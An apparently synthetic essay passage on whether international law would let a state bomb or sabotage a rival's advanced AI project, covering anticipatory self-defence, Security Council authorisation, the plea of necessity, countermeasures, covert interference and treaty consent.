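The best argument for letting D act relies on the size and speed of the possible harm, as does Article XII of the draft treaty. A sufficiently advanced AI might permanently disarm a country within days, after preparations that nobody outside the company could see. If D had to wait for a visible attack, it would then have no time to respond. Scher and colleagues add that governments do not accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology.

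If those forecasts are right, the existing rule could fail completely when a state most needs it. Heller conceded something similar about hypersonic missiles, and AI might act even faster.

The reply is that a mistaken strike could also be catastrophic. If N has nuclear weapons, D would be accepting a risk of nuclear war now to avoid a disaster that might never occur. A rule based only on the harm from waiting will therefore justify war too often. N could use the same rule against D's own AI project, or bomb D's airfields because it expected D to strike.

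Heller's concern about pretexts is also more serious for data centres than it was for reactors. Bombing a rival's data centres would destroy some of the most valuable equipment in the rival's economy, and the attacker's companies would benefit. Even if the attacking government sincerely feared the technology, other states would have good reason to doubt its motives.

Israel's ambassador made much the same argument in 1981, when he told the Security Council that the scope of self-defence had grown with the power of weapons. No member accepted the argument. In *Atmospheric Intervention?*, Martin expects it to be made again about "climate rogue states", and notes that others have already tried to relax the rules because of nuclear proliferation, terrorism, cyberattacks and humanitarian crises. Each of these dangers is real, but if every new danger widened the exception, little of the ban on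 force would remain.

The argument from scale is better suited to persuading governments to make a new rule than to showing that D already has a right to act. If the danger is to everyone, states have a reason to decide together what to do about it, since D's mistakes would also harm countries that D had not consulted.

### Security Council authorisation

The Security Council can already act on a danger of this kind. It needs only to find a threat to the peace, so nobody would have to prove that N intended to attack or that an accident counts as an armed attack. The Council could begin by ordering inspections or sanctions, and authorise force only if those failed.

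Security Council authorisation is the most suitable legal route for a danger that might come from an accident, but the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can both veto it. The Council might authorise action against a smaller country's project if they both agreed. It could not authorise force against either of them without that country's consent, and a permanent member could also use its veto to protect an ally.

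A veto would not give D a right to act alone. Even Sir Humphrey Waldock, whom Israel quoted in 1981, held that after the United Nations had failed, a state could act only if an attack was "manifestly imminent". D would still have to establish whether an attack was imminent, which it could not do before the veto.

### The plea of necessity

D might admit that bombing N is illegal but plead necessity, an excuse in international law that is separate from the requirement that self-defence be necessary. Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the conditions. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state making the plea must not have helped to cause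 the situation.

The main case on the plea of necessity concerned dams on the Danube. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build them, but stopped work in 1989 because it feared damage to wildlife and to Budapest's drinking water. In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest but rejected Hungary's plea.

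D would want to quote the International Court of Justice, which wrote that a peril may be imminent "however far off it might be", as soon as it is established to be certain and inevitable. Under this definition, imminence doesn't depend on how soon the harm would occur, which is what supporters of the last-window test want. But the court required certainty that the harm would happen, whereas D claims that it will lose its chance to prevent a possible harm. The court also held that the "mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is insufficient.

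Both sides had filed a great deal of scientific evidence. The judges said they did not need to decide which scientists were right, because Hungary's own requests for more studies showed how uncertain the danger was. D would be in a similar position to Hungary if experts still disagreed about whether N's project could lead to a catastrophe.

Hungary's plea also failed for other reasons that would count against D. Hungary could have treated the river water instead of abandoning the dam, though that cost more, and negotiations were under way. It had also helped cause the situation, because in 1989 it asked to speed up the work only three months before suspending it. A government that was racing to build the same kind of AI, or had sold N the chips, would face a similar objection.

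In any case, Article 26 rules out the plea for a breach of a peremptory norm, and Gill notes that states widely accept the ban on force as peremptory. D might argue that only the gravest uses of force breach the peremptory norm, but bombing another country's main data centres would be hard to describe as minor.

The plea of necessity could be more useful for milder measures. If a trade agreement obliged D to keep selling chips to N, D might invoke necessity to justify stopping the sales. The 2001 wording helps D a little, because it refers to "an essential interest" where the earlier draft had "an essential interest of the State", so D could cite humanity's survival as well as its own. D would still have to show a grave and imminent peril, and might owe N compensation.

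### Countermeasures and covert interference

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make another state stop breaking the law. Under Article 50, countermeasures do not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force, so they could not justify an air raid or the threat of one. D might still suspend a treaty or withhold something it owed N as a countermeasure.

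In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may take countermeasures only if the other state has already broken the law, the injured state has asked it to stop or make reparation, and the response is proportionate to the injury. Czechoslovakia met the first two conditions, because Hungary had broken the treaty and ignored repeated requests to resume work. But Czechoslovakia then diverted the river, taking 80–90% of its water, which the judges found disproportionate. They therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible, as a countermeasure must also be.

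D would have trouble meeting the first condition, since no treaty forbids N from developing advanced AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a possible basis for finding a breach. It argues that international human rights law, read with the precautionary principle, requires states to address the threat from AI and to cooperate with others on it. If courts accepted this, N might break the law by refusing to regulate its companies or to discuss the danger. But the theory is new, and D would have to show that it was entitled to respond on behalf of people whom N's failure put at risk. The argument is more useful to a state that needs to defend its own domestic restrictions on AI companies.

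Corn and Jensen suggest that some covert interference would not need to be justified as a countermeasure or as self-defence. They conclude that certain cyber operations against a rival's AI data could stay below the threshold of force without breaking the rule against intervention, though they do not recommend such operations. They say whether interference is coercive depends on its purpose, including whether the state behind it is trying to dictate the other state's actions.

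That reasoning is a problem for mutual assured AI malfunction, the system of deterrence by sabotage that Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues described. The system is meant to make rivals abandon their bids for dominance. Under Corn and Jensen's approach, a covert operation that only slowed N's research might not be coercive, but open threats to keep sabotaging N until it gave up probably would be.

States may also want stricter rules on interference as they depend more on AI. Lawfare argues that existing law does not adequately protect the equipment used for training, because it generally requires demonstrable harm or coercion and may not cover unauthorised access by another state. A government that asks for better protection of its own data centres would have to give up some of its freedom to interfere with those of other countries.

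### Consent in advance

N could agree in a treaty to let other parties act against projects on its territory. Corn and Jensen list consent, along with Security Council authorisation and self-defence, as one of the three exceptions to the ban on force. The other parties could rely on N's agreement most easily if N still consented at the time of the strike.

A treaty would also make the milder measures easier to justify. It could set a verifiable limit on training and provide for inspections of N's data centres. Exceeding the limit would breach international law, so other parties could respond with countermeasures that did not involve force. They would not need to predict when a model would become dangerous, because they would already have agreed on the limit.

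The limit would be a milestone that states had chosen, and its legal value would come more from their agreement than from the science behind it. It would not bind a country that refused to join the agreement, so D would need another legal ground for bombing a project there.
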